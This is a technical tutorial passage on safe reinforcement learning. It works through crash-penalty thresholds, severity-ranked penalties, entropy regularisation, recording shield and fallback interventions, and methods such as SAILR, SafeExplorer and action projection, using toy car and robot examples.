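If a designer accepts some risk, such as one crash in a hundred trips, there may be no penalty that reliably produces that level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns a point and then always leads to failure. With a discount factor of γ = 0.1, the point adds 0.1 to the agent's return and a penalty of p subtracts 0.01p. Taking the risky action with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ. If the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

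With a penalty, the agent's return is

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the return is highest at θ = 1, where the agent always fails. If p is above 10, the return is highest at θ = 0, where the agent never fails. At exactly 10, the return is zero for every θ, so the permitted policy and the policy that always fails are both optimal.

In a larger task, raising the penalty usually moves the agent through several increasingly safe policies. But the agent can jump from a policy that fails in 5% of episodes to one that never fails, without ever settling on one that fails in 1%. A designer who wants a particular failure rate has to constrain the risk directly, or adjust the penalty during training while measuring how often the agent fails.

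### When failure depends on chance

The formulas for c and p assume that an unsafe action always ends in failure. If it only sometimes does, the agent receives the penalty less often, so the penalty must be larger to have the same effect. The calculation is easiest in an episodic task without discounting.

Suppose that, leaving out the penalty, the average return per episode lies between G_min and G_max for every policy. Some policy never fails, and every unsafe policy fails with a probability of at least η. An unsafe policy then returns at most G_max − ηp, while a safe one returns at least G_min. The safe policy wins if

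p > (G_max − G_min)/η.

If returns range from 0 to 10 and every unsafe policy fails in at least 1% of episodes, a penalty above 1,000 is enough. When no policy is completely safe, the same formula gives a penalty that makes the agent choose the safest policy available. In that case, η is the smallest difference in failure probability between the safest policies and any other.

The weakness of this calculation is that η can be zero when actions vary continuously. Suppose an agent can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, earns x, and fails with probability x², and each failure incurs a penalty p. Its average return is x − px², which is highest at x = 1/(2p). With a penalty of 1,000, the best speed is 0.0005 and the chance of failure is one in four million. That may be acceptable, but no finite penalty reduces the chance to zero.

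Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build a similar threshold from two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest average number of steps that an episode can last, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The *Minmax penalty* is the reward for an unsafe ending given by

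the smaller of R_MIN and (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C,

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest rewards per step. This closely resembles the threshold with η. An episode of D steps can change the return by about D(R_MAX − R_MIN), and C takes the place of η.

If two different policies are equally safe, the difference in their risk is zero, so C is zero and the formula gives an infinite penalty. Nearly every task has such policies, so a usable version of the formula has to ignore pairs with the same risk. The range of rewards also has to include zero. If every move has a reward of −1, R_MIN and R_MAX are both −1, and the formula gives a penalty of one point, no matter how long a safe route is.

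According to the paper's main theorem, any reward below the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, and any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. The paper's own example contradicts the second claim.

In that example, an agent starts between an unsafe state and a middle state that leads to the goal. One action heads for the middle state and the other for the unsafe state, but each goes the wrong way with probability q. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − q at each step and otherwise stays there. The agent loses one point for every move, unless the move takes it into the unsafe state, in which case it receives a penalty instead.

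With q = 0.4, leaving the middle state takes 1/0.6 = 1.67 moves on average, so an agent that reaches the goal through it loses 2.67 points in total. The first action ends at the goal with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so the first is better once the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.67. The formula gives a much larger penalty of 2/0.2 = 10, because the longest average episode is 1 + 0.6 × 1.67 = 2 moves and the difference in safety is 0.2. A penalty of 5 is half the Minmax penalty, but it still makes the optimal policy as safe as it can be.

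Nangue Tasse and colleagues come close to noticing this. They report that a penalty based on controability alone, which is 5 here, produces safe policies when q is close to 0.5. They present this as surprising, but it contradicts the second half of the theorem. In this 2023 version, the Minmax penalty is best treated as an upper limit on what the designer needs, not the exact threshold. Its inputs are also hard to measure because D and C cover every possible policy, so the paper estimates the penalty during training instead.

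### Infinite penalties and the price of giving up

An infinite penalty makes these calculations unnecessary if at least one policy is certain never to fail. But if every policy might fail, the agent can't rank them, because they all have the same expected return. Suppose the car can either brake, which is certain to end in a crash, or swerve, which has a 20% chance of ending in one. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 1,000 for braking and 200 for swerving, so the agent swerves. With an infinite penalty, both have an expected return of minus infinity.

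In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) state this condition in a theorem about training language models. They train a small model to solve maths problems while keeping its reasoning close to that of a larger model. They use the larger model to measure how improbable each part of the small model's answer is. If the average improbability of the text so far ever exceeds a budget, the answer counts as a failure, however well it continues. The theorem concerns the limit as the penalty for failure grows indefinitely. If the resulting problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1.

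The theorem's guarantee holds only if some policy can stay within the budget, because otherwise every policy has a value of minus infinity. Zimmer and colleagues consider this condition mild because it excludes only budgets that no method could meet. They suggest setting the budget so that correct answers from a model trained by imitation already stay within it.

That check shows only that some answers stay within the budget, not that a model always produces them. A language model normally picks each word at random, and no word has a probability of exactly zero. Unless something blocks the forbidden words, the model has at least a tiny chance of breaking the limit, and with an infinite penalty that chance counts as much as certain failure. In practice, the researchers used a penalty of 20, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. According to the paper's summary, the trained models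 met the limit almost always during training but only about 80% of the time on new problems.

Automated planning has a related problem with *dead ends*, which are states from which the goal is out of reach. If a plan's cost is the number of steps to the goal, a plan with any chance of a dead end has an infinite average cost. One remedy is to set a finite price P for giving up. The cost of a state is then the smaller of P and the cost of carrying on with the best action:

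cost(s) = min{P, min over a of [cost of a + average cost of the next state]}.

No state can cost more than P, so the planner can compare any two plans. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per minute. A short route takes 30 minutes, but the robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck after 10 minutes and having to give up, which adds the penalty P. A longer route takes 45 minutes and has no dead ends. The short route costs 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (10 + P) = 28 + 0.1P on average, so the robot should take the longer one if P is above 170.

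If the penalty P is too low, the robot gives up when it could still succeed. With a P of 50, it would abandon any delivery that needs another 60 minutes. P should therefore exceed the duration, in minutes, of the longest journey the designer would want the robot to complete. Alternatively, the planner can first minimise the probability of a dead end and use travel time only to break ties. This is a sensible way to interpret an infinite penalty, but as usual with a strict ranking, even the slightest reduction in risk outweighs any delay.

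### Penalties for several kinds of harm

So far, every failure has had the same penalty, which can teach the car a bad emergency response. Suppose the car is at speed 4 with 5 free cells ahead, can either brake or turn onto the icy track, and loses 21 points for any crash, with γ = 0.9. Braking earns 3 points and then 2 before a crash at speed 1 on the third move, for a return of 3 + 1.8 − 0.81 × 21 = −12.2. The icy track earns 4 points three times before a crash at speed 4 on the fourth move, for a return of −4.5. The agent prefers the later but far more violent crash because its penalty is discounted more and the extra driving earns points.

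Making the penalty depend on the harm corrects this. If the penalty is 21 times the square of the car's impact speed, it is still 21 for the crash at speed 1 but 336 for the one at speed 4. Braking still has a return of −12.2, but the icy track now has a return of −234. The penalty for the mildest crash must exceed the safety threshold, or the agent might cause mild crashes on purpose to earn more reward.

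A strict ranking of harms needs larger gaps. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the penalty by a factor C_p at each level of severity. The factor has to be larger than the number of steps in the longest route that the agent might need to take to avoid a harm. If no such route takes more than 19 steps, a factor of 20 is enough. With a cost of 0.1 points per ordinary step, the levels are:

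| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Passing through an undesirable region | 2 |
| Passing through a forbidden region, or ending in the wrong place | 40 |
| Ending in the worst place | 800 |

A detour of 19 ordinary steps incurs a penalty of 1.9 points, which is less than the penalty for one step through an undesirable region. Nineteen steps through undesirable regions incur 38 points, less than a single step through a forbidden one. The agent therefore accepts any necessary amount of a lesser harm to avoid a greater one. Leahy and colleagues describe the factor as the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid a bad region. If the designer sets it to 5, the agent may cut through such a region to save 10 steps.

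The proof assumes that outcomes are deterministic and rewards are not discounted. With a factor of 20, a 4% chance of passing through a forbidden region carries an average penalty of 1.6 points. That is less than the 2 points for a path sure to cross an undesirable region, so the agent would take the chance. To keep the ranking strict even then, a designer has to multiply the gap by 1/η. Discounting can also reverse the order. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 40 that comes 30 steps later counts for only 1.7 points, less than a penalty of 2 now.

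Each additional level also multiplies the largest penalty, which can become too large for the computer to represent accurately. With a factor of 1,000, the worst ending carries a penalty of 100 million points, and 32-bit rounding then erases the 0.1 points for an ordinary step, just as it erased the differences between masked scores. Leahy and colleagues note that smaller factors than the proof requires often work and let the agent learn faster. If the designer needs many strict levels, ranking the rules separately, as a rule-based fallback does, is easier than fitting them all into one reward.

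### Policies that stay partly random

Many popular training methods use *entropy regularisation*, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied by adding α times the *entropy* of its policy to the reward at every step. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero if the agent always picks the same action and ln 3, or about 1.1, if it picks among three equally often. The *temperature* α determines how much this variety counts. The program of Thomas and colleagues also uses entropy regularisation, so their guarantee does not strictly apply to the policies they trained.

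The optimal policy under this objective is the softmax of the action values, each divided by α. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty can eliminate the chance that the agent chooses an unsafe one. If α = 1 and braking has a value 4.6 points higher than holding speed, the agent holds speed about once in 100 decisions. Each additional 2.3 points reduces that chance by a factor of ten, so with a gap of 6.9 points the agent holds speed about once in 1,000 decisions.

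Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that penalties can nevertheless bring the policy arbitrarily close to the best policy that obeys the safety rule exactly. They also prove that when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, both policies have the same most probable action in each state. An engineer can therefore train the agent with a penalty above that threshold and have the finished system always take its most probable action. During training, the agent still picks actions at random, and only a mask or shield can keep it from occasionally choosing an unsafe one.

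The entropy bonus also raises the penalty needed, because the agent can collect the bonus on the way to a crash. Adding the largest possible bonus to r_max in the formula of Thomas and colleagues accounts for this. For the car with α = 1, that raises r_max from 4 to 5.1 and the one-off penalty from 21 to about 27. This is enough to make a safe action the most probable one, as long as the episode ends at the crash and the agent has learned its values accurately.

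In return, the entropy bonus can encourage the agent to keep its distance from danger. A safe policy chooses only among safe actions, so its entropy is at most the logarithm of their number. At speed 4, the bonus is zero with 6 to 9 free cells, where braking is the only safe action, and can reach 0.69α with 10 or more. In a simulated walk past a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that higher temperatures moved the most probable path away from the edge. The path became longer but tolerated more random errors in the agent's movements. In a simulation without such errors, a penalty for falling would not have produced this tolerance by itself.

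## Recording fallback steps in the training data

A reinforcement learning agent learns from records of its steps, each of which holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a fallback overrides the agent, the record should hold the action the system carried out, because that action led to the reward and the next state. If the agent proposes speeding up towards an obstacle and the fallback brakes instead, a record that holds only the proposed action may teach the agent that speeding up is as good as braking.

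### Four ways to record one step

Suppose the car is at speed 3 with 7 free cells. The agent proposes to speed up, which is unsafe, so the fallback brakes. The car moves 2 cells, earns 2 points and ends at speed 2 with 5 free cells left. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record such a step. The table uses a penalty of 1 point and γ = 0.9. The last column gives the recorded reward plus 0.9 × 4.61, where 4.61 is the best safe return from the next state.

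| What the program records | Action | Reward | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Speed up | 2 | 6.15 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Speed up | 1 | 5.15 |
| Executed action | Brake | 2 | 6.15 |
| Both, as two records | Speed up; brake | 1; 2 | 5.15; 6.15 |

Recording the proposed action gives speeding up the same value as braking. This is correct while the shield stays on, because the car brakes when the agent proposes speeding up, but it is badly wrong if the car later drives without the shield. Even with the shield, the agent may have no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. At speed 4 with 6 free cells, for example, every proposal ends in braking, so all proposals would have the same value without the penalty.

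When the executed action is recorded, the agent learns a value for braking that is correct with or without the shield, but it learns nothing about speeding up. If a neural network starts with an estimate of 10 for speeding up, the agent will keep proposing to speed up, the fallback will keep braking, and no record will correct the estimate. Storing both records solves this problem.

The right choice also depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from actions that the current policy chose. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from actions that an older policy or another controller chose. Krasowski and colleagues expect the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and the executed action to suit off-policy ones.

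Recording executed actions can bias an on-policy algorithm towards the fallback action. Suppose the policy gives speeding up a probability of 0.5, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.2. A typical on-policy method with a softmax policy raises the score for braking by 0.8 times the return when the recorded action is braking, and lowers it by 0.2 times the return otherwise. If all actions are equally good, these changes should cancel on average, and they do when braking makes up 20% of the records (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0). But if the fallback replaces every attempt to speed up with braking, braking is the executed action in 70% of steps. The average change is then 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5 times the return, so the policy shifts towards braking even though braking is no better than the other actions.

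*Q-learning*, a common off-policy method, avoids this bias because it keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state. More examples of braking make the estimate for braking more accurate but don't raise it.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, averaging results over five learning algorithms. Recording the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest return and the fewest interventions, both with random replacement and with projection. Recording the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more. The harm was most visible with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. They recommend the penalty where possible and the executed action only for off-policy learning, but warn that an agent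 might exploit the penalty in other tasks.

With a mask over a list of actions, the proposed and executed actions are normally identical, but they differ on steps where the mask blocks every action and the fallback acts. Even in a masked system, then, storing both actions and whether the agent or the fallback was in control at every step is worthwhile, because the engineer can later produce any of the four records from this log.

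### When the next state has no safe action

Q-learning updates the value of an action towards a target:

reward + γ × highest value of any action in the next state.

Krasowski and colleagues compute a masked agent's target using the highest value among the safe actions only. Otherwise the target could depend on an action that the shield never allows, so its estimate never improves. If the next state has no safe action, the highest value is undefined. Code can hide this problem, just as it can hide an all-blocked mask. For example, a program that replaces blocked values with −100,000,000 produces a target of about −90 million, which can ruin a network in a single update.

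Krasowski and colleagues provide no target for this case because their framework is designed to prevent it. The designer has three main options, which differ most when the check is cautious. Suppose the check requires one more free cell than necessary, and the car holds speed 4 with 11 free cells. This should leave 7, enough for the check to accept braking. But the obstacle moves one or two cells closer during the step, leaving 6 or 5, and the safe action set is empty in both cases. Full braking can still stop the car with 6 cells left, but not with 5. The table gives the target for holding speed, with a penalty of 21 for a crash.

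| Treatment of the next state | 6 cells left | 5 cells left |
|---|---|---|
| Use the value of the fallback | 4 + 0.9 × 5.61 = 9.0 | 4 − 0.9 × 12.2 = −7.0 |
| End the episode with a penalty of 5 | 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| End the episode without a penalty | 4 | 4 |

Only the fallback's value distinguishes a false alarm from a crash. To use it, the program replaces the undefined maximum with its estimated value for the action the fallback will take. It can learn this value only if it records the actions executed while the fallback is in control. If the fallback runs for several steps, the program can instead add up the discounted rewards until the agent regains control, then add the discounted value of the state at that point.

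A terminal penalty is easier to implement, and it makes sense if the designer regards every empty set of safe actions as an incident. But the agent also learns to avoid states where the only fault was in the safety check. Ending the episode without a penalty gives the next state a value of zero, which can lead the agent to prefer failure when rewards are negative.

### Crashes and time limits

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. A crash also ends the recording, but there are no more rewards after it, so the target is just the last reward. After a time limit, the car could have driven on, so the target should still include γ times the estimated value of the next state. Programmers call ending with a crash *termination* and ending at a time limit *truncation*.

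Treating a time limit as a termination makes safe driving look less valuable than it is. On an endless open road at speed 4, the car earns 4 points per step, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 with γ = 0.99. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and the agent can't see how many remain. One record in a hundred then has a target of only 4, and the learned value V settles where

V = 4 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

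which gives 201. A crash costs the agent everything it would have earned afterwards, so this error also halves that loss.

The opposite mistake, recording a crash as a time limit, can teach the agent to prefer crashing. If the penalty is 21, the target for the crashing move should be −21. With the crash recorded as a time limit, the program adds 0.99 times the network's value estimate for the crashed state. No recorded step starts from that state, so training never corrects the estimate directly. If the estimate is 100, the target becomes +78.

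Fallbacks make this confusion more likely. An episode may end because the car crashed, time ran out while it was braking, or the program reset it after a successful emergency stop. The engineer can ask whether the car could still have earned rewards if the program had let it continue. A car that has stopped with 20 free cells ahead could still earn rewards, so resetting it is a truncation.

### SAILR: a takeover that ends the episode

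A designer can also end the episode on purpose in the training data whenever the fallback takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with an algorithm called SAILR. When a backup policy takes control in the real environment and tries to keep the system safe, SAILR records the action the agent proposed, a reward of −1 and a move to a final state that never yields another reward. It leaves the backup policy's steps out of the agent's data, although it can use them to improve the rule for taking over. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train the agent on this data.

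SAILR assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the car's points have to be divided by 4. At speed 4 with 9 free cells, proposing to hold speed triggers a takeover and returns −1. Braking leads to the best safe course, which returns 8.05/4 = 2.01. Since an agent that avoids takeovers never earns less than zero, triggering one is never worthwhile if another action would avoid it. A one-point penalty is enough because the agent loses the point on the unsafe move. The crash penalties calculated earlier have to be much larger because they arrive after a delay and must outweigh the rewards earned on the way to the crash.

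To decide when to take over, SAILR estimates the discounted probability of failure if the agent's action is followed by the backup policy. It then subtracts the same estimate for the backup policy's own action, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η. As a result, it may do nothing when a crash is certain. At speed 4 with 5 free cells and γ = 0.99, the estimate is 0.970 for braking and 0.980 for holding speed, because discounting gives a later crash less weight. The difference of 0.01 is below a threshold of η = 0.05, so the agent keeps control and may hit the obstacle at speed 4 instead of speed 1. Wagener and colleagues want the rule to be inactive in such states so that the agent can explore where the backup policy can't help. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a real car would need a separate fallback in those states.

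SAILR's main advantage is a guarantee for the finished policy without the shield. By contrast, the lane-changing agents of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff collided in about a quarter of tests once the safety layer was off. If SAILR's agent comes within ε of the best possible return in the modified problem, its discounted failure probability exceeds the estimate for the backup policy by at most

(η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

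where σ allows for risk estimates that are too optimistic. This bound is hard to make useful. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.01 already adds 0.01/0.01 = 1, and no probability exceeds 1 anyway. Returns can reach 100 in this case, so an agent that falls just one point short of the best return also makes the bound meaningless. Wagener and colleagues do report far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard methods in simulated robotics tasks, which is better evidence for the method than the size of the bound.

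The guarantee needs another condition if the agent can't perform the backup itself, as with an emergency stop. Wherever a takeover can occur, the agent must have some action that would not trigger it. This condition fails in any state where the shield rejects every action, and the agent loses its point there whatever it proposes.

### SafeExplorer: learning from the whole episode

SAILR's agent gets no data from after a takeover. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated walking robots, keeps the whole episode but lets only the agent's own steps change the policy directly through the reward. The agent has control while the robot's height and tilt are close to those of normal standing. Outside this region, a recovery controller takes over, often for many steps, until the robot is back inside. The region starts small and grows during training.

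Their formula for the direction in which to change the policy is

average of (sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the agent's own steps) × return of the whole episode.

∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more probable in state s. The formula works because the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, the controller's choices and the environment's responses. Changing the policy changes only the agent's factors, so the other factors don't appear in the gradient. The return still includes the rewards received during and after a recovery, so the agent learns from the consequences of needing one.

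*Importance sampling*, the usual correction for data from another controller, divides the agent's probability of each action by the controller's. This is impossible when the controller always picks one exact value from a continuous range, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues' formula does not use the controller's probabilities.

Recording the controller's actions as the agent's own would bias the policy, as it did with the braking car. Daneshmand and colleagues say that recording the actions the agent would have proposed during a recovery would also bias it, but this is doubtful for a plain policy gradient. The controller doesn't use these proposals, so they can't affect the return. If the program samples them from the current policy, the upward and downward changes they cause cancel on average. The proposals still add noise, which is a good reason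 to leave them out.

SafeExplorer also calculates the value of the state in which a recovery begins. The agent earns no task reward in training while the controller acts, and a fall brings a single terminal reward. If the recovery takes k steps, the value is:

- γᵏ × the value of the state where the agent regains control, if the recovery succeeds
- γᵏ⁻¹ × the terminal reward, if the robot falls on the last of these steps.

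For example, with γ = 0.99, a ten-step recovery that ends in a state worth 50 has a value of 45.2. If the robot falls on the tenth step and the terminal reward is −20, the value is −18.3, because no future value is added after a fall. If data collection stops in the middle of a recovery, the program provisionally treats the recovery as a success and uses an estimated future value, so it doesn't record a time limit as a fall. The calculation is exact only if both the robot and the controller behave deterministically; otherwise it is one sample of the possible outcomes.

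Finally, the agent learns to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries. The unbiased formula does not cover this imitation step, so the complete algorithm is biased, as Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO on three robots, with ten training runs each. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial robot dog. The last column of the table also includes the falls from training the recovery controller, as if that controller were used for only one run.

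| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three robots. The first reduction applies to an engineer who already has a recovery controller, and the second to one who must train it on the same robot. Methods without a recovery controller can also keep falls low. Constrained policy optimisation, which sets a limit on falls, had 838 falls on Ant, about as many as SafeExplorer, but earned less than half the reward. On Go1, it fell more often than PPO.

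The unbiased formula was not enough on its own. On HalfCheetah, it gave the lowest reward of all the variants tested until the researchers added the calculated recovery values. On Ant, where the controller completed only 70% to 91% of recoveries in a replay test, the full algorithm reached the target reward in all ten runs, while no variant without the selective imitation did so in more than two. A variant that treated recovery steps as if the agent had chosen them had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full algorithm, but it also lacked the other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

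Daneshmand and colleagues keep the controller active after training, and on Go1 it was still acting in about 5% of steps at the end. They also found that a bad enough controller is worse than none, as weak controllers on another walking robot led to about three times as many falls as PPO. They recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training.

### When different proposals have the same result

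Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which can remove information the agent needs to improve. Suppose the car could change its speed by any amount between −1 and 1, and only changes of 0 or less are safe. Projection turns proposals of 0.2 and 0.9 into 0, so both lead to the same reward and next state, and the agent can't tell that 0.2 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. With several controls, such as steering and throttle, the agent loses information only along the direction projection moves the action. It can still learn from differences along the edge of the safe set.

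Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building projection into training. Both use a policy and a *critic*, a network that estimates values.

In the first approach, projection is part of the environment. The program records the proposed action, and the learning algorithm stays unchanged. A perfect critic would give proposed actions of 0.2 and 0.9 the same value, because projection turns both into the same executed action. The policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates, so it gets no direction for improvement where those estimates are flat.

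In the second, projection is the last layer of the policy, and the critic receives only executed actions. To improve the policy, the program multiplies the critic's slope by the projection's slope. The projection outputs 0 for every proposal above 0, so its slope there is zero, and so is the product.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. For algorithms that use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values, the individual updates are also identical. The two versions differ for deterministic policies. When projection is part of the environment, errors in the critic, which is never perfect in practice, may leave a large enough gradient for the policy to escape. The gradient is exactly zero when projection is part of the policy, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

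The standard remedy in the first version is to subtract from the reward w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1 and an executed action of 0, the penalty is 0.81 for proposing 0.9 and 0.04 for proposing 0.2, so the agent again has a reason to move towards safety. The critic also includes the penalty in its long-term estimates, which discourages actions that lead to interventions later.

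In the second version, a penalty in the reward can't help, because the program still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Earlier researchers added the distance directly to the quantity that the policy minimises. This moves an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further, and it doesn't account for later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict the discounted sum of all future penalties for the proposed action. The second critic's slope doesn't pass through the projection, so it can guide the policy into the interior of the safe set.

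The researchers tested the methods on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With a deterministic policy and no remedy, treating projection as part of the environment worked clearly better in three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Some runs that treated it as part of the policy never learned the task. With the remedies, at least one form of the policy version always matched or beat the environment version with its penalty. But the policy version had two remedies, and the researchers reported the best of four values of w for each, which gave it more chances to do better. It also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

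For most projects, it therefore makes sense to start with projection in the environment and a distance penalty. The penalty does not always help. In the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the unsafe area, it slightly reduced the return of the agent that chose actions at random. On the pendulum, large values of w did considerable harm.

Both versions assume that a safe action exists. In their experiments with projection, Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the program without a solution, so it needed a fallback. On such a step, every proposal leads to the same executed action, and aliasing affects all directions at once. A distance penalty would then train the agent to propose whatever the fallback did. If the fallback brakes fully (−1), the penalty is 1.9² = 3.61 points for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for a proposal of −0.9. The agent would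 learn to copy the fallback even where its manoeuvre fails, unless the program applies the penalty only after successful manoeuvres, as SafeExplorer does with imitation.

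## Tuning the penalty during training

A large crash penalty makes it harder for the agent to find the best safe policy in a limited number of steps, while it still tries random actions and its value estimates are still wrong. In theory, no penalty is too large, because the best safe policy never incurs it.

### How a large penalty slows learning

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The agent starts next to the lava, gains 1 point at the goal and loses 0.1 points on every step. A random move replaces the agent's chosen move with a probability of 0.25 per step, so even the best possible policy sometimes fails. The researchers trained agents with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, using lava penalties from 0 to 5 points, and averaged the results over 70 runs.

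With small penalties, the agents settled on unsafe policies and their episodes ended early. With large penalties, they took longer to settle on a policy. The published curves use normalised scales, so they show the direction of this trade-off but not how many extra training steps it takes to avoid each failure. With no penalty, the agent has a reason to enter the lava, because the deductions for each step on any route of more than ten steps add up to more than the goal reward, while the lava ends the episode without a penalty.

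Some of the delay comes from the learning rate, since each update moved these agents' value estimates only one-tenth of the way to the new target. An estimate that starts at 0 needs 44 updates to come within 0.01 of a penalty of 1, and 59 to come that close to a penalty of 5. Chance adds to the delay. With a penalty of 5, one slip into the lava can lower the estimate for the chosen move by about half a point, half the value of the goal, even if the move was a good one.

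A large penalty causes a further problem in a neural network, because all the network's estimates share the same parameters. Suppose a training batch of 256 records contains one crash with a penalty of 2,000. The estimate for the crash is off by 10%, or 200 points, and the other estimates are each off by 1 point. Training usually minimises squared errors, so the crash contributes 40,000 to the total and the other 255 records contribute 255. The update then corrects the crash estimate and may undo much of what the network has learned about ordinary driving.

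When the penalty is large, exploration can also change the behaviour the agent learns. At speed 4 with 6 free cells, the toy car must brake, and its only other action is to hold speed. If the agent picks a random action 10% of the time, it holds speed 5% of the time and then crashes on the next move. With γ = 0.9, the penalty lowers the expected return by 0.045 times its size, which is 0.85 points for a penalty of 18.9 and 45 points for a penalty of 1,000. The best safe return from this state is only 5.61. An on-policy algorithm includes the effect of its random actions in the values it learns, so with the larger penalty it learns to slow down long before it has to. Q-learning leaves this effect out because its targets assume the agent takes the best action at the next step.

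Thomas and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulated robots. When they set the penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer safety violations, but the robots took longer to learn the task.

### A starting value and two ways to update it

The calculated threshold, such as 18.9 points for the toy car, is a sensible starting value for the penalty. Designers rarely know all the inputs to the calculation in advance, but the program can estimate some of them as it trains.

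Thomas and colleagues' program recalculates the penalty after every episode from the smallest and largest rewards it has observed. With γ = 0.99 and a ten-step horizon, rewards between 0 and 1 give a one-off penalty of 10.6. If the robot learns to run faster and earns rewards of up to 3 per step, the penalty rises to 31.7. The program also applies the current penalty whenever it reuses an old record of a failure, because if the penalty were stored in the record, the program would keep training on outdated values.

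This method is sensitive to outliers. A single faulty reading that produces a reward of −50 would raise the first penalty from 10.6 to 5,539. The program should therefore reject rewards outside the range that the reward function can produce.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the agent's value estimates instead. Their program sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values so far, counting both rewards and value estimates. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the agent discovers how much it can gain or lose. In the lava grid, this learned penalty balanced failure rate and training time well. The penalty also grew when the researchers made the agent slip more often.

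In tasks with irrecoverable states, however, the learned penalty can grow without limit. Suppose the highest value so far in the toy car task is 8 and the lowest is 0, so the penalty is the difference, 8. At speed 4 with 2 free cells, every move ends in a crash, so the agent learns a value of −8 for this state. This raises the penalty to 16. Once the agent has learned the new value, the penalty rises to 24, and it keeps growing in this way. In the lava grid, the penalty eventually stops growing because a good move usually gets the agent away from the lava. The published procedure has no upper limit, so a designer who uses it for a vehicle should add one, such as the calculated threshold.

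Developers can tell from the training log whether a penalty suits the task, whichever method they used to set it. In a simulated robot task, Nangue Tasse and colleagues recognised risky policies partly by their short episodes, in which the agents collected reward quickly and then collided.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes get shorter while returns rise | Penalty too small | Whether episodes that end in a crash return more than safe ones |
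| An irrecoverable state has a higher value than a safe one | Penalty too small, or values not yet accurate | The exact return of both states, calculated by hand or in a simulator |
| The agent stands still or never reaches the goal | Penalty too large, or reward too rare | Whether a second run with half the penalty makes progress |
| Estimates for ordinary states jump after each crash | Penalty too large for the network | The crash records' share of the training error |
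| The agent crashes in training but not when random actions are off | Exploration | Whether a mask or shield covers the training runs |

In the last case, raising the penalty won't help, since the agent has already learned which action is right. In the other cases, the designer should change the penalty by a factor of about two and compare several runs at each value, because runs with the same penalty can differ a lot.

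### Adjusting the penalty to the failure rate

A designer who accepts a small failure rate can let the program search for the penalty. The program charges a penalty λ, or *multiplier*, for each failure and updates it after every round of training:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured failure rate − permitted failure rate),

with a minimum of zero. If the permitted rate is 1%, the measured rate is 5% and the step size is 100, λ rises by 4.

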